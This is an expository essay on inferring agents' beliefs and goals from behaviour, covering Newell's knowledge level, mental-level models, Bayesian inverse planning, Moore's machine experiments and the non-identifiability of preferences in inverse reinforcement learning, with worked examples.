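| Size | Colour | Shape | Pretty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Red | Square | Yes |
| Big | Black | Circle | Yes |
| Small | Black | Circle | No |

AQ11 might conclude that anything big or red is pretty. This doesn't follow from the examples, and "anything big or square is pretty" fits them equally well. An observer who knew only what AQ11 had seen could not deduce which rule it would print. The observer could ascribe background knowledge to the program, for instance that either "anything big or red is pretty" or "anything big or black is pretty" is true. The small black circle would then rule out the second rule. But AQ11 also learned to diagnose 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples, and to explain that in the same way, an observer would have to say that it had started out with knowledge about soybeans,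 which Dietterich considered absurd.

Predicting AQ11 requires looking at the symbol level, where the program prefers rules with the fewest alternatives joined by "or". This preference concerns the form of a rule and isn't a belief about soybeans or anything else in the world. Dietterich conjectured, without proof, that no single set of background beliefs could replace such a preference. He reported an exception for cases where the program chooses from a finite list of possible rules.

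Dietterich also invented a program that generates random strings of bits, reads them as sentences where it can, and adds each sentence to its beliefs unless it contradicts them. By his definition the program gains knowledge as it runs, and he used it to show that this kind of learning needs no input from the world. The example also shows that "knowledge" in Newell's sense has little to do with truth.

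Chess makes the trouble with LEX more obvious. At the knowledge level, anyone who has learned the rules knows the best move in every position, so a grandmaster's years of study add no knowledge. Dietterich found this very unsatisfying and suggested dividing the grandmaster into two parts. One part knows the rules and could in principle search through every game. The other is a store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions, and its knowledge grows with study. This division accounts for the grandmaster's learning, but it makes whether someone has learned anything depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary.

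Dietterich made the idealisation explicit in a later chapter, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*. To find out what a program knows, an observer asks what it would do with unlimited time and memory. Programmers already talk this way. In Newell's example, a programmer says that a chess program "can't avoid the tie, because it doesn't know about repetition of positions". The programmer means that no amount of processing with the program's existing procedures and data would produce the right move, and that someone has to add something.

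In his 1990 book, Newell wrote that a system is intelligent "to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system" (quoted in Augusto 2021, *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*). This suggests another way to describe the grandmaster, in which she knows the same things about chess as a beginner but is better at using them in the time available. LEX likewise became more intelligent with practice without coming to know more. Most people would say the grandmaster knows more, and it seems a real weakness of the theory that it can't account for this without dividing her into parts.

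### Marr's computational level, and Newell's second thoughts

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, proposed a similar division in his book *Vision* (1982). His top level, the computational theory, states what a system computes and why. The next level down covers the representations and the algorithm that carry out the computation, and the lowest level is the hardware. The name "computational" is confusing because the top level leaves out the steps of the computation. At the top level, a cash register computes sums, whether it works in decimal or binary and with gears or transistors. LEX's improvement would not show up at Marr's top level either, since the program went on computing the same answers by a quicker method.

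Marr's level usually describes one process, such as working out depth from the images in two eyes, and gives a definite output for each input. Newell's describes a whole agent that chooses actions, and it may not determine which action the agent chooses. Marr's account can apply to a process that has no goals of its own, but the principle of rationality applies only to systems that have goals.

Newell returned to the subject in *Reflections on the knowledge level* (1993), which appeared after his death in July 1992. Andrew Basden, an information systems researcher at the University of Salford, quoted from it in two 2001 papers. By then, at least 328 publications had cited Newell's original paper, more than any of his other papers, but Basden found that hardly anyone had discussed the idea critically. Newell reported that some people had told him the paper was "rather hard to understand",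 and that nobody had taken seriously, or even been intrigued by, his proposition that the knowledge level "was not invented". According to Daniel Bobrow, also quoted by Basden, Newell's main regret was that no one had worked out the technical details.

Engineers who built programs from experts' knowledge added some of the structure that Newell left out. *The Knowledge Level Hypothesis* describes a "two step rationality", in which the engineers first lay out a framework for solving a certain kind of problem and then fill it with knowledge about the particular case.

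Basden raised a harder problem about neural networks, which can give results that make sense at the knowledge level but seem to have no symbol level underneath. Newell's definition of knowledge still applies to them, because it refers only to the principle of rationality and the agent's behaviour. But Newell explained how a physical machine can have knowledge by pointing to its symbols and the processes that use them, and a neural network would need a different explanation.

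## Working out beliefs and goals from behaviour

Newell's man in the restaurant needed to know what his friend wanted. Newell said the man could infer this from what she had done before, but didn't say how. Researchers have since worked out two procedures, both of which use the principle of rationality to work back from what an agent did to the beliefs and goals that would have made it sensible. One procedure, from computer science, discards any belief that would have made the action a mistake. The other, from psychology, gives each candidate belief or goal a probability.

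In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) set out to formalise the practice that McCarthy and Newell had recommended. Their *mental-level model* describes an agent by its beliefs, its preferences and a rule for choosing when it is unsure. The model is qualitative because the agent either takes a possibility seriously or ignores it, without assigning it a probability.

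### Knowledge and belief as sets of worlds

The main example in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1995) is a robot looking for a small can, which is in one of three positions, A, B or C. The robot is able to recognise a can from two metres away. Its *local state* is the information it currently has, namely its position reading and whether it has seen the can. A *possible world* combines a local state with a compatible state of the environment, such as the can being at B.

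If the robot is in local state *l*, PW(*l*) is the set of possible worlds in which its local state would be *l*. The robot *knows* whatever is true in all of them. Before it has seen the can, PW(*l*) includes worlds with the can at A, at B and at C, so the robot doesn't know where the can is. It does know its own position if its position reading is always right. As in Newell's account, an agent in this model also knows everything that follows from what it knows, because the consequences are true in the same worlds.

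The robot's *beliefs* depend on a smaller set, B(*l*), which contains the worlds in PW(*l*) that it treats as plausible. If the can is at A in every world in B(*l*), the robot believes that the can is at A, though it may be wrong. B(*l*) must contain at least one world. The fewer worlds it contains, the more the robot believes, since more statements are true in all of them.

An observer who understands the robot's sensors can work out PW(*l*) without watching it move. To work out B(*l*), she has to watch what the robot does and know its preferences. Brafman and Tennenholtz represent these preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible future. In the example, finding the can is worth 30 minus the number of metres travelled.

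Suppose the robot believes the can is at A or B, and considers going to A first and then, if necessary, to B. A is about 11 metres away and B is another 4 metres from there, so the plan is worth 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. This list, (19, 15), is the plan's *perceived outcome*. It has no entry for C because the robot isn't taking C seriously.

The robot also needs a rule for comparing such lists. Under *maximin*, it picks the plan with the best worst case, and this plan's worst case is 15. Under the *principle of indifference*, it picks the plan with the best average, and this plan's average is 17. Brafman and Tennenholtz's *agency hypothesis* is that an agent always follows a plan whose perceived outcome is best according to the agent's rule. They thought this was reasonable for machines because people design machines for a purpose, and a machine acts as its designer's agent.

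### Choosing a corridor

A delivery robot shows how an observer can infer a belief from a choice. The robot can take a short corridor, which may be blocked, or a long one, which never is. The short corridor is worth 10 if clear and 0 if blocked, and the long one is worth 6 either way. The observer knows these payoffs and that the robot uses maximin.

The robot takes the long corridor. If it had believed that the short one was clear, it would have compared 10 with 6 and taken the short one, so the observer can rule out that belief. But the observer can't tell whether the robot believed that the short corridor was blocked or was unsure whether it was. In either case it would have compared 0 with 6 and taken the long one, because the worst case for the short corridor is also 0 when the robot is unsure.

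The observer could separate them by opening a third route, through the loading bay, that is worth 3 if the short corridor is clear and 8 if it is blocked. (Perhaps staff use the bay for something else when the corridor is clear.) The worst cases are now:

| The robot believes the short corridor is | Short corridor | Long corridor | Loading bay | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 10 | 6 | 3 | Short corridor |
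| Blocked | 0 | 6 | 8 | Loading bay |
| Either (it is unsure) | 0 | 6 | 3 | Long corridor |

Each belief now leads to a different choice, so one choice is enough to identify the belief. If the robot still takes the long corridor, it is unsure.

Brafman and Tennenholtz call this kind of search constraint satisfaction, because the observer looks for a belief that satisfies the agency hypothesis given everything else she knows. In their example, a robot looking for a can takes a path suited to searching positions A and B. If it had believed the can was at one particular position, it would have gone straight there, and if it had thought all three positions were possible, it would have kept nearer the middle. The observer therefore ascribes to it the belief that the can is at A or B.

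When several beliefs fit the behaviour, their 1995 algorithm returns the *most general* one, which makes the fewest assumptions. With only two corridors, this means describing the robot as unsure. McCarthy's preference for ascribing no unnecessary beliefs supports the same choice, since an unsure robot has fewer beliefs than one that is certain of a blockage.

### When no belief fits

Sometimes no belief can explain an agent's action. If the long corridor were worth −1, for example, the short one would be better even when blocked, so a maximin robot would have no reason to take the long one, whatever it believed. If it took the long one anyway, the observer would have to conclude that she was wrong about the payoffs or the decision rule, or that the robot isn't this kind of agent.

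With many choices, the failure can be harder to see. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994), in *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, described a class of "goal-seeking" agents to which an observer can ascribe beliefs. Their theorem covered only payoffs of 0 and 1, i.e. failure and success. In *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997), they gave conditions for a maximin agent with any payoffs, as long as no two are equal. (The corridor example can meet this requirement if the long corridor is worth 6.1 when the short one is blocked, which changes none of the choices.)

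The conditions depend on what an observer can infer about plausibility from the agent's choices. Suppose a maximin robot's sensors leave it open whether the short corridor is clear, and it still prefers the short corridor to the long one. If it took both possibilities seriously, it would prefer the long one, so it must be ignoring the possibility of a blockage. The observer can then record that it treats "clear" as more plausible than "blocked". She does the same for every other pair of worlds where she can tell from a choice which one the robot ignores.

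The first condition is that these comparisons must not form a cycle. For example, the short corridor might be clear, blocked by a trolley or flooded. If the robot treats "clear" as more plausible than "trolley", "trolley" as more plausible than "flood", and "flood" as more plausible than "clear", no world can count as its most plausible one.

The other condition relates the robot's preferences when many worlds are possible to its preferences when only two are. Suppose the robot prefers plan *a* to plan *b*, and *w* is the world where *b* does worst among those the robot finds most plausible. The robot must still prefer *a* to *b* when it knows that the actual world is either *w* or any given one of the other most plausible worlds. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that an observer can ascribe beliefs of this kind to a maximin agent if and only if both conditions hold.

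Applying this result takes a lot of data. The observer must know how the agent would rank all its actions in every state of information, including what it would do if its preferred action became unavailable. She could get these rankings from a program she can run as often as she likes. If she has only watched a robot make three deliveries, she can only check whether its behaviour so far has violated the result's conditions.

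### Predicting the next step

Ascribing a belief to the can-finding robot is only useful for prediction if the observer also knows how the belief will change. In the 1995 paper, the observer first works out the robot's beliefs from its path. She then updates them with anything the robot has just seen and predicts that it will take the best action given the updated beliefs. If the robot believes that the can is at A or B, she expects it to keep going until it can see which. If it sees the can at B, she expects it to turn towards B.

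The revision follows a rule that Brafman and Tennenholtz call *admissibility*. The agent keeps all the plausible worlds that are consistent with its new information and drops the rest. If none are left, it may believe anything consistent with that information. Suppose there is a fourth position, D, and the robot finds that the can is at neither A nor B. Its old beliefs don't determine whether it will now believe the can is at C, at D, or at one of the two without knowing which, so the observer has to wait for its next move to find out.

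An admissible agent that remembers all its earlier states behaves as if it had a fixed ranking of the possible starting worlds. It always believes in the highest-ranked worlds that it hasn't yet ruled out. Brafman and Tennenholtz also showed that assuming admissibility restricts the observer very little. If she can ascribe beliefs to an agent at the start, and again whenever it has to abandon all its plausible worlds, she can ascribe admissible beliefs to it throughout.

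That theorem also assumes the *sure-thing principle*. If the agent prefers one plan to another when it takes one set of worlds seriously, and also when it takes a second set seriously, it must prefer that plan when it takes both sets seriously together.

The theorem shows only that the machine's behaviour will look, from outside, like that of an agent with a ranking. It doesn't describe how the machine really updates anything. Brafman and Tennenholtz pointed out that the update itself might be a complex routine in assembly language.

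### Planning in reverse

The corridor robot never makes mistakes, but a person might take the long way round because she was thinking about something else. An observer using maximin would then rule out what she really believed. *Bayesian inverse planning* avoids this by allowing for mistakes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision works back from the image to the scene. Similarly, planning turns a goal into actions, and an observer works back from the actions to the goal.

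She does this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability she gave the goal before the agent moved. P(actions | goal) is how likely these actions would be if that were the goal. ∝ means "is proportional to". She multiplies the two probabilities for each goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The probability of the actions comes from a model of planning in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

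P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a* to an agent with the goal in question, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and its mistakes become rare as β grows.

Suppose a woman steps out of a lift, with the kitchen to her left and the printer to her right. The observer thinks that the two are equally likely to be her goal. Each step towards her goal is worth 2 to her and each step away is worth 0, with β = 1. If she wants the kitchen, she steps left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. If she wants the printer, she steps left with probability 0.12. After one step to the left, the probability that she is going to the kitchen is

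0.88 × 0.5 / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

After two steps to the left, the probability that her goal is on the left is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 0.98. If she then takes one step to the right, it drops back to 0.88. Under maximin, her behaviour would be inexplicable, because no fixed goal makes all three steps best.

The answer depends on the priors and the value of β that the observer starts with. If she had given the kitchen a prior of only 0.1, because the woman is carrying a memory stick, one step to the left would raise the probability to 0.45 and two steps to 0.86. With equal priors and β = 0.5, one step would give 0.73 instead of 0.88.

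The observer also has to decide what kinds of goal to consider. In the example, she assumed that the woman had one goal throughout. If the woman instead had a one in four chance of switching to the other goal before each new step, the probability that she wants the kitchen after the third step would be only 0.26, since she has probably changed her mind. If the woman were equally likely to have either goal at every step, whatever she wanted before, the earlier steps would give no information about her current goal and the probability would be 0.12.

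### Mazes and food trucks

To test whether people infer goals in this way, Baker and colleagues showed participants animated figures moving through simple mazes towards objects. In the model, each figure could stay put or move in one of eight directions. A step along the grid carried a penalty of 1, and a diagonal step carried a penalty of √2. Staying put also carried a penalty of 1, so a figure had a reason to keep moving until it reached its goal.

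In one experiment, participants judged the figure's goal while it was still on its way. In another they judged what its goal had been earlier, and in the third they used its past behaviour to predict where it would go next. Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with models that had different priors over goals. One model assumed a fixed goal, one let the goal change, and one allowed subgoals. They also tested a heuristic based on the figure's latest movements, which is the extreme case of the changing-goal model.

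They reported that inverse planning predicted people's judgements with "surprising quantitative accuracy", and concluded that, at least in mazes, people infer goals by something close to rational inference. They also found evidence that people are flexible about the kinds of goal they consider. Earlier research suggests that infants can already infer goals at six to twelve months. When they watch moving shapes, they can infer any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two.

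The close fit shows that people apply the intentional stance in an orderly way. It does not show how often their conclusions about a real agent are correct, because the animated figures in the maze experiments had no goals for participants to be right or wrong about.

The 2009 models also assumed that the figure could see the whole maze, so its beliefs about the maze were always correct and only its goal had to be inferred. In 2017 the same three researchers and Julian Jara-Ettinger dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Participants watched a hungry student walk around a campus where food trucks could park in two places, one of them hidden behind a building. In one scene, the student walks past a Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

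Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck appears. The detour made sense only if he wanted something more than Korean food and thought it might be round the corner. He turned back when he saw Lebanese food, so that wasn't what he was hoping for. The model produces the same inference by estimating desires and beliefs together. Its estimates matched participants' ratings of his desires very closely and their ratings of his beliefs somewhat less closely.

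### The corridor with probabilities

An observer who knows the goal can use the same method to infer beliefs. Suppose the delivery robot now chooses by average payoffs, with β = 1. The observer starts with three equally likely possibilities: the robot is certain that the short corridor is clear, is certain that it is blocked, or thinks the two are equally likely. The robot then takes the long corridor.

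| The robot thinks the short corridor is | Probability with two routes | Probability with the loading bay also open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Blocked | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.42 | 0.79 |

The results resemble those from maximin, except that no probability drops to zero. With two routes, the observer can almost rule out "clear" but has little basis for choosing between the other two possibilities. Opening the loading bay makes "unsure" much more likely than either alternative.

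The robot's beliefs can also have degrees. If *p* is the probability it gives to the corridor being clear, the short corridor is worth 10*p* to it on average, the long one 6, and the loading bay 8 − 5*p*. A robot that never makes mistakes takes the long corridor only if *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Brafman and Tennenholtz's model has a single category, "unsure", for everything between certainty that the corridor is clear and certainty that it is blocked.

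### Which beliefs are worth mentioning

Inverse planning produces a probability for every combination of beliefs and goals, far more than anyone would say about another person. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) proposes that people pick out the beliefs that best explain the behaviour they saw. In its experiment, participants watch a player collect keys hidden in boxes, then rank statements about what the player believes.

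The paper's model scores each statement about the player on how likely it is to be true, how informative it is, and whether the belief it describes affected what she did. "She thinks there is a key in box 2 or box 3" is more likely to be true than "she thinks there is a key in box 3", but less informative. She presumably also believes that box 1 is still where she last saw it, but if that had no effect on her route, it would be odd to mention it. This gives a way to calculate which beliefs are unnecessary in McCarthy's sense.

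How an ascribed belief should change over time is less obvious than Brafman and Tennenholtz's rule suggests. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider agents that try to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once, and that may not be able to tell whether they already have. They prove that an observer can always ascribe to such an agent beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, given what it has sensed and done, provided that the agent also assumes it hasn't succeeded yet.

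For example, a man presses the button at a pedestrian crossing. Its light is broken, so he can't tell whether the press has registered, and he presses it again. The second press matters only if the first one failed, so he does best to act as if it had. His behaviour therefore fits the belief that the first press failed, even if he has no evidence for this. An observer might do better to say that he is making sure, but she can't tell from his actions which description to use.

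An observer who can see the mechanism has more evidence than one who sees only behaviour. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) start from a machine whose internal states and dynamics are known, and ask whether those states can be consistently read as beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of choosing actions with incomplete information.) The beliefs must change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and the machine's outputs must be the best actions given those beliefs and some goal.

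We can apply the test of belief to a counter that goes up by one for each red ball that arrives and down by one for each blue ball. Suppose we read its count as a belief about whether an urn is two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, so a count of 1 corresponds to a probability of 2/3 and a count of 2 to 4/5. This reading is consistent. But if the counter sticks at 2, the reading fails, because another red ball should raise the probability to 8/9 and the count doesn't change.

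The test checks whether the machine's beliefs and actions fit together, so the machine can pass even if its picture of its surroundings is completely mistaken and there is no urn. The test is also very strict. Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating, so a machine that only came close would fail, as would any person.

### When the observer has the wrong rule

All these methods assume a rule for choosing actions, and if that assumption is wrong, an ascription can be wrong without any visible sign of error. Suppose the long corridor is worth 4 instead of 6. The robot is unsure about the short corridor and chooses by average value, so it values the short corridor at 5, the long one at 4 and the loading bay at 5.5, and takes the loading bay. An observer who thinks it uses maximin will conclude that it must firmly believe the short corridor is blocked, when it is actually unsure.

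Her mistake shows only when something changes. If the loading bay closes, she will predict that the robot takes the long corridor, because she thinks it believes the short one is blocked. Instead, it takes the short one, which has the higher average. To explain this, she has to say that it now believes the short corridor is clear, although it has received no new information. This unexplained switch from one certainty to the opposite is good evidence that she has the wrong rule.

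Brafman and Tennenholtz give a small table that shows how much the rule matters. The agent doesn't know which of two states is the actual one, and four common rules recommend four different actions:

| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Rule that recommends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a*₁ | 60 | 10 | Minimax regret |
| *a*₂ | 40 | 20 | Competitive ratio |
| *a*₃ | 30 | 21 | Maximin |
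| *a*₄ | 70 | 1 | Maximax |

Maximax chooses the action with the highest possible outcome, which is 70. An action's *regret* in a state is how much less it yields than the best action in that state. For *a*₁ it is 10 in state 1 and 11 in state 2, and every other action has a regret of at least 20 in one state. Competitive ratio divides the two yields instead of subtracting them.

An observer who doesn't know an agent's payoffs can't tell from its choices alone, however long she watches, whether it follows maximin, minimax regret or competitive ratio. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that if maximin can account for the agent's choices, so can the other two rules, each with different payoffs. The observer has to assume something in advance, and for a machine she would probably start with what its designers wanted it to do.

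Maximin can look absurd. In another of Brafman and Tennenholtz's examples, one action yields 1 in each of a hundred states, while the other yields 1,000 in ninety-nine of them and 0 in the last. A maximin agent picks the first. They replied that this is counterintuitive only if the numbers are sums of money. If the numbers are utilities that an observer has ascribed to a maximin agent, they already reflect how it chooses. This is a fair defence of maximin as a way of summarising choices, but it is less help to someone trying to discover an agent's beliefs, because she needs to know the payoffs before she sees what the agent does.

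The observer must also decide how rational the agent is. Lang (2004), in *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents’ Actions*, imagines someone walking between points on a map. He starts at A and wants to reach E, and the shortest route goes through C. He walks to F instead. From F he can go back to A or carry on through H, which leads to E by a long way round. What an observer should predict depends on what she assumes about him:

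| | He may change his plan on the way | He sticks to his first plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He always finds the shortest route | Back to A | No prediction |
| He avoids only pointless steps | Back to A or on to H | On to H |

The top right cell has no prediction because someone who always finds the shortest route and sticks to it would never have gone to F. As a compromise, Lang suggested that the observer assume people stick to their plans until their actions no longer fit this assumption, and then allow that they may have changed their minds.

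Inverse planning assigns probabilities to the goals on an observer's list. These always add up to 1, even if every goal on the list makes the agent's actions very unlikely. The observer can check how unlikely the actions were under each goal, but the final probabilities don't show it. If the agent's real goal isn't on the list, the goals that are on it still receive all the probability.

Allowing for noise doesn't solve this either, because the model treats each mistake as a separate accident. Suppose the woman from the lift always turns left because the door on the right sticks, and she reaches the printer by going round the back. After her first two steps to the left, the observer assigns a probability of 0.98 to her wanting the kitchen. A third step raises it to 0.998, because the observer counts each repetition of the habit as fresh evidence for the wrong goal. The observer could discover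 the mistake by swapping the two rooms and watching her turn left again.

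## Why different ascriptions can fit the same behaviour

The observer by the lift could catch her mistake by swapping the two rooms, because the woman's desire and her habit would then lead to different places. Some rival ascriptions predict the same behaviour however the observer rearranges the building. McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking gives a reason to expect few of these.

### McCarthy's cryptogram

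Someone solving a cryptogram guesses what kind of cipher it is and what some of the letters stand for, and stops when the guesses produce a sensible message. She hasn't proved that no other message is possible, but, as McCarthy pointed out, people almost never find two different solutions unless the text is very short. By the same argument, if an observer finds a set of beliefs that makes good sense of enough behaviour, there is probably no very different set that explains it equally well.

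For ordinary ciphers, this confidence is justified. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 how to calculate the length of text a code-breaker needs. Take a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout. It has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. English is so predictable that only about one string of *n* letters in 2^(3.2*n*) makes sense, so the number of wrong keys that give a sensible message is roughly

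2^(88 − 3.2*n*)

A five-letter message in a simple substitution cipher has a great many possible solutions. QXVJD, for example, might mean "lunch" or "bread". The expected number of false solutions drops below one at about 28 letters, and at 40 letters the chance of a false solution is around one in a trillion.

The calculation depends on the key being short. In a one-time pad, every letter of the message has its own random shift, so the key is as long as the message. QXVJD could then stand for any five-letter word, and a longer text doesn't narrow the possibilities, because each added letter has its own random shift too.

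In McCarthy's analogy, the cipher corresponds to whatever connects a system's beliefs and goals with its actions. His argument is good if this connection is simple and stays the same, as it does for an agent that always does what it thinks best. But if the observer may suppose any connection she likes, the cipher is like a one-time pad, and she can make any beliefs and goals fit the behaviour.

McCarthy's second reason was that if people could often find radically different ascriptions that were equally good, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in the beliefs we ascribe to our acquaintances.

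### Testing a sealed machine

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, studied a simpler version of the observer's problem in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). He asked what someone can learn about the internal states of a sealed machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. One of his machines has four states. Here it is with two buttons and a lamp:

| State | Lamp | Button A leads to | Button B leads to |
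| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Off | State 4 | State 3 |
| 2 | Off | State 1 | State 3 |
| 3 | Off | State 4 | State 4 |
| 4 | On | State 2 | State 2 |

Suppose a tester has this table and finds the lamp off. The machine must be in state 1, 2 or 3, and for any two of these there is a test that would tell them apart. Button A, for instance, turns on the lamp from state 1 but not from state 2. But button A also sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, and button B does the same to states 1 and 2. So whichever button she presses first, she loses the chance to tell one pair of starting states apart. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits what experiments can reveal about both the position and the velocity of an electron.

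A tester with two copies of the machine in the same state could press A on one and B on the other, then work out from the two lamps which state they started in. With a single copy, she may not be able to find out the starting state, but after one press she always knows the current state and can predict everything the machine will do from then on.

She is worse off without the table, because Moore proved that for any finite series of tests, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently later. If she knows the maximum number of states the machine could have, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough test will identify its structure, except for duplicate states that always behave alike.

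This is encouraging for McCarthy, because enough testing can settle how a machine of limited size behaves. But Moore's table doesn't include beliefs. One observer could describe the machine in state 4 as thinking that someone is at the door, and another could describe it as wanting to wake the household. Pressing the buttons would never give them evidence for one description over the other.

### Changing a belief and a goal together

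McCarthy allowed that beliefs and goals might have to be defined jointly, and his thermostat shows why. Swapping its beliefs broke his rationality criterion only because its goal stayed the same. Suppose we also change the goal, so that the thermostat wants hot rooms to get hotter and cold rooms to get colder. When the room is cold, it thinks the room is too hot and calls for heat to make it hotter. When the room is hot, it thinks the room is too cold and turns the heat off. It sends the same messages as an ordinary thermostat.

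Like McCarthy's, this ascription has three beliefs and one goal, so it is just as economical. It is absurd because the thermostat would be wrong about the room whenever it acted. The thermostat's behaviour fits both ascriptions, and we rule out the perverse one because we expect a working thermostat to be right about the temperature.

A person's goals can be harder to judge, because the same action can fit opposite goals if the beliefs behind it are also opposite. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds a pair of tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter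 him by letting him win big, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

McGregor and colleagues state that we can't infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without knowing its beliefs, and we can't infer its beliefs without knowing something about what it values. In the corridor example, the observer already knew the robot's payoffs.

Letting Alice see Bob's cards would test what she wants, if we assume that she does what best serves her goal. She would know who will win, so she should call with the better hand if she wants money and with the worse one if she wants Bob. But if she reliably does the opposite of what serves her goal, calling with the better hand would show that she wants Bob.

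### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer infers what people want by observing them. They assumed that the computer already knows the person's *policy*, π, which gives the action the person would take in every possible situation. The computer has to explain the policy by a *reward function* *R*, which scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. All the person's reasoning is in the planner, including the mistakes. The pair fits the behaviour if

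*p*(*R*) = π

Every reward function passes this test with some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

A small case makes the choice concrete. A man eats in a canteen that serves soup and salad. He takes soup on cold days and salad on warm ones, except that when the soup is behind a pillar he takes salad whatever the weather. At least four pairs fit everything he does:

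| Reading | What he wants | How he chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | Soup on cold days, salad on warm days | Takes the dish he most wants of those he notices, and never notices soup behind the pillar |
| Mirror image | Salad on cold days, soup on warm days | Takes the dish he *least* wants of those he notices, and never notices soup behind the pillar |
| Fully rational | Soup on cold days if it isn't behind the pillar, otherwise salad | Always takes the dish he most wants |
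| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule: soup on cold days if it isn't behind the pillar, otherwise salad |

Negating both the planner *p* and the reward function *R* in any pair leaves the behaviour unchanged. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). For example, a person who maximises *R* acts the same in every situation as a person who minimises −*R*.

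The method from the previous section can't help here. Opening a loading bay revealed the robot's belief because the observer was sure of its decision rule. If an agent is known to be rational, observing it in enough different environments can in principle determine its reward function, apart from changes that don't affect its behaviour, such as doubling every score. But the four readings of the man in the canteen imply the same behaviour wherever the soup is, so observing him in more environments can't distinguish between them.

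### Why simplicity doesn't choose the intended split

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and most of the canteen readings look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose the shortest program for the intended pair is a million bits long. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. A short extra program, say a hundred bits, can turn that policy into a planner that ignores its input and add a reward of zero everywhere. The indifferent reading therefore needs at most 1,000,100 bits. The same method works for the fully rational reading, which gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. So the intended pair can never be much simpler than these two, and it may be far more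 complex. The mirror image needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

Three other measures of simplicity don't help either. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent planner still does well because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't rule out a reward of zero, which is as simple as possible, and requiring a simple planner doesn't rule out one that always takes the best action.

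In the case of the cryptogram, the indifferent reading is like saying that the message was blank and the whole cipher text was the key. The fully rational reading is like saying that nobody enciphered anything and the sender meant to write QXVJD. Both explanations are simple, and a code-breaker rejects them because she knows what English looks like, not because she has found a simpler one.

The theorem assumes a reasonable programming language, in which negating a function or picking the best of several actions takes little code. Without this restriction, someone could invent a language that expresses the intended pair in one symbol. The theorem also assumes that the planner can be any function from rewards to policies. Armstrong and Mindermann count two pairs as about equally simple if their lengths differ by less than some small constant, but a difference that small can still matter. A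 method that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit would make a theory a hundred bits longer less probable by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. If the intended pair were the shortest way to produce the policy, simplicity might still favour it strongly over the indifferent and fully rational readings.

Much therefore depends on whether the intended pair is a lot longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they call this a conjecture. They point out that any reasonable account of a person must include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes what each person would pay, but not which part of the price is a mistake. They conclude that the intended pair contains more information than the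 policy and must be more complex.

That last step is weak. The phrase "the first million digits of π" (here π is the number) is much shorter than the digits themselves, yet it gives us information that they don't. The mirror-image argument doesn't need the conjecture, because minimising is no harder to program than maximising. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to expect the intended pair to be shorter than its mirror image.

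In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one possible. McGregor and colleagues found that any system that doesn't act at random can be described in a similar way, as believing that it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. They suspect that such a description will rarely if ever be useful, but their framework gives no way to rank it below a better one.

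### A list of past choices

A real observer never has a complete policy, only a list of what someone did, so the simplicity of a reading matters. Suppose she has watched the man take fifty lunches, and the canteen then introduces a hot stew. A reading that only lists his fifty choices, with no goal behind them, gives her no way to predict whether he will try it. If she reads him as wanting something hot on cold days, she can predict that he will, though she might be wrong.

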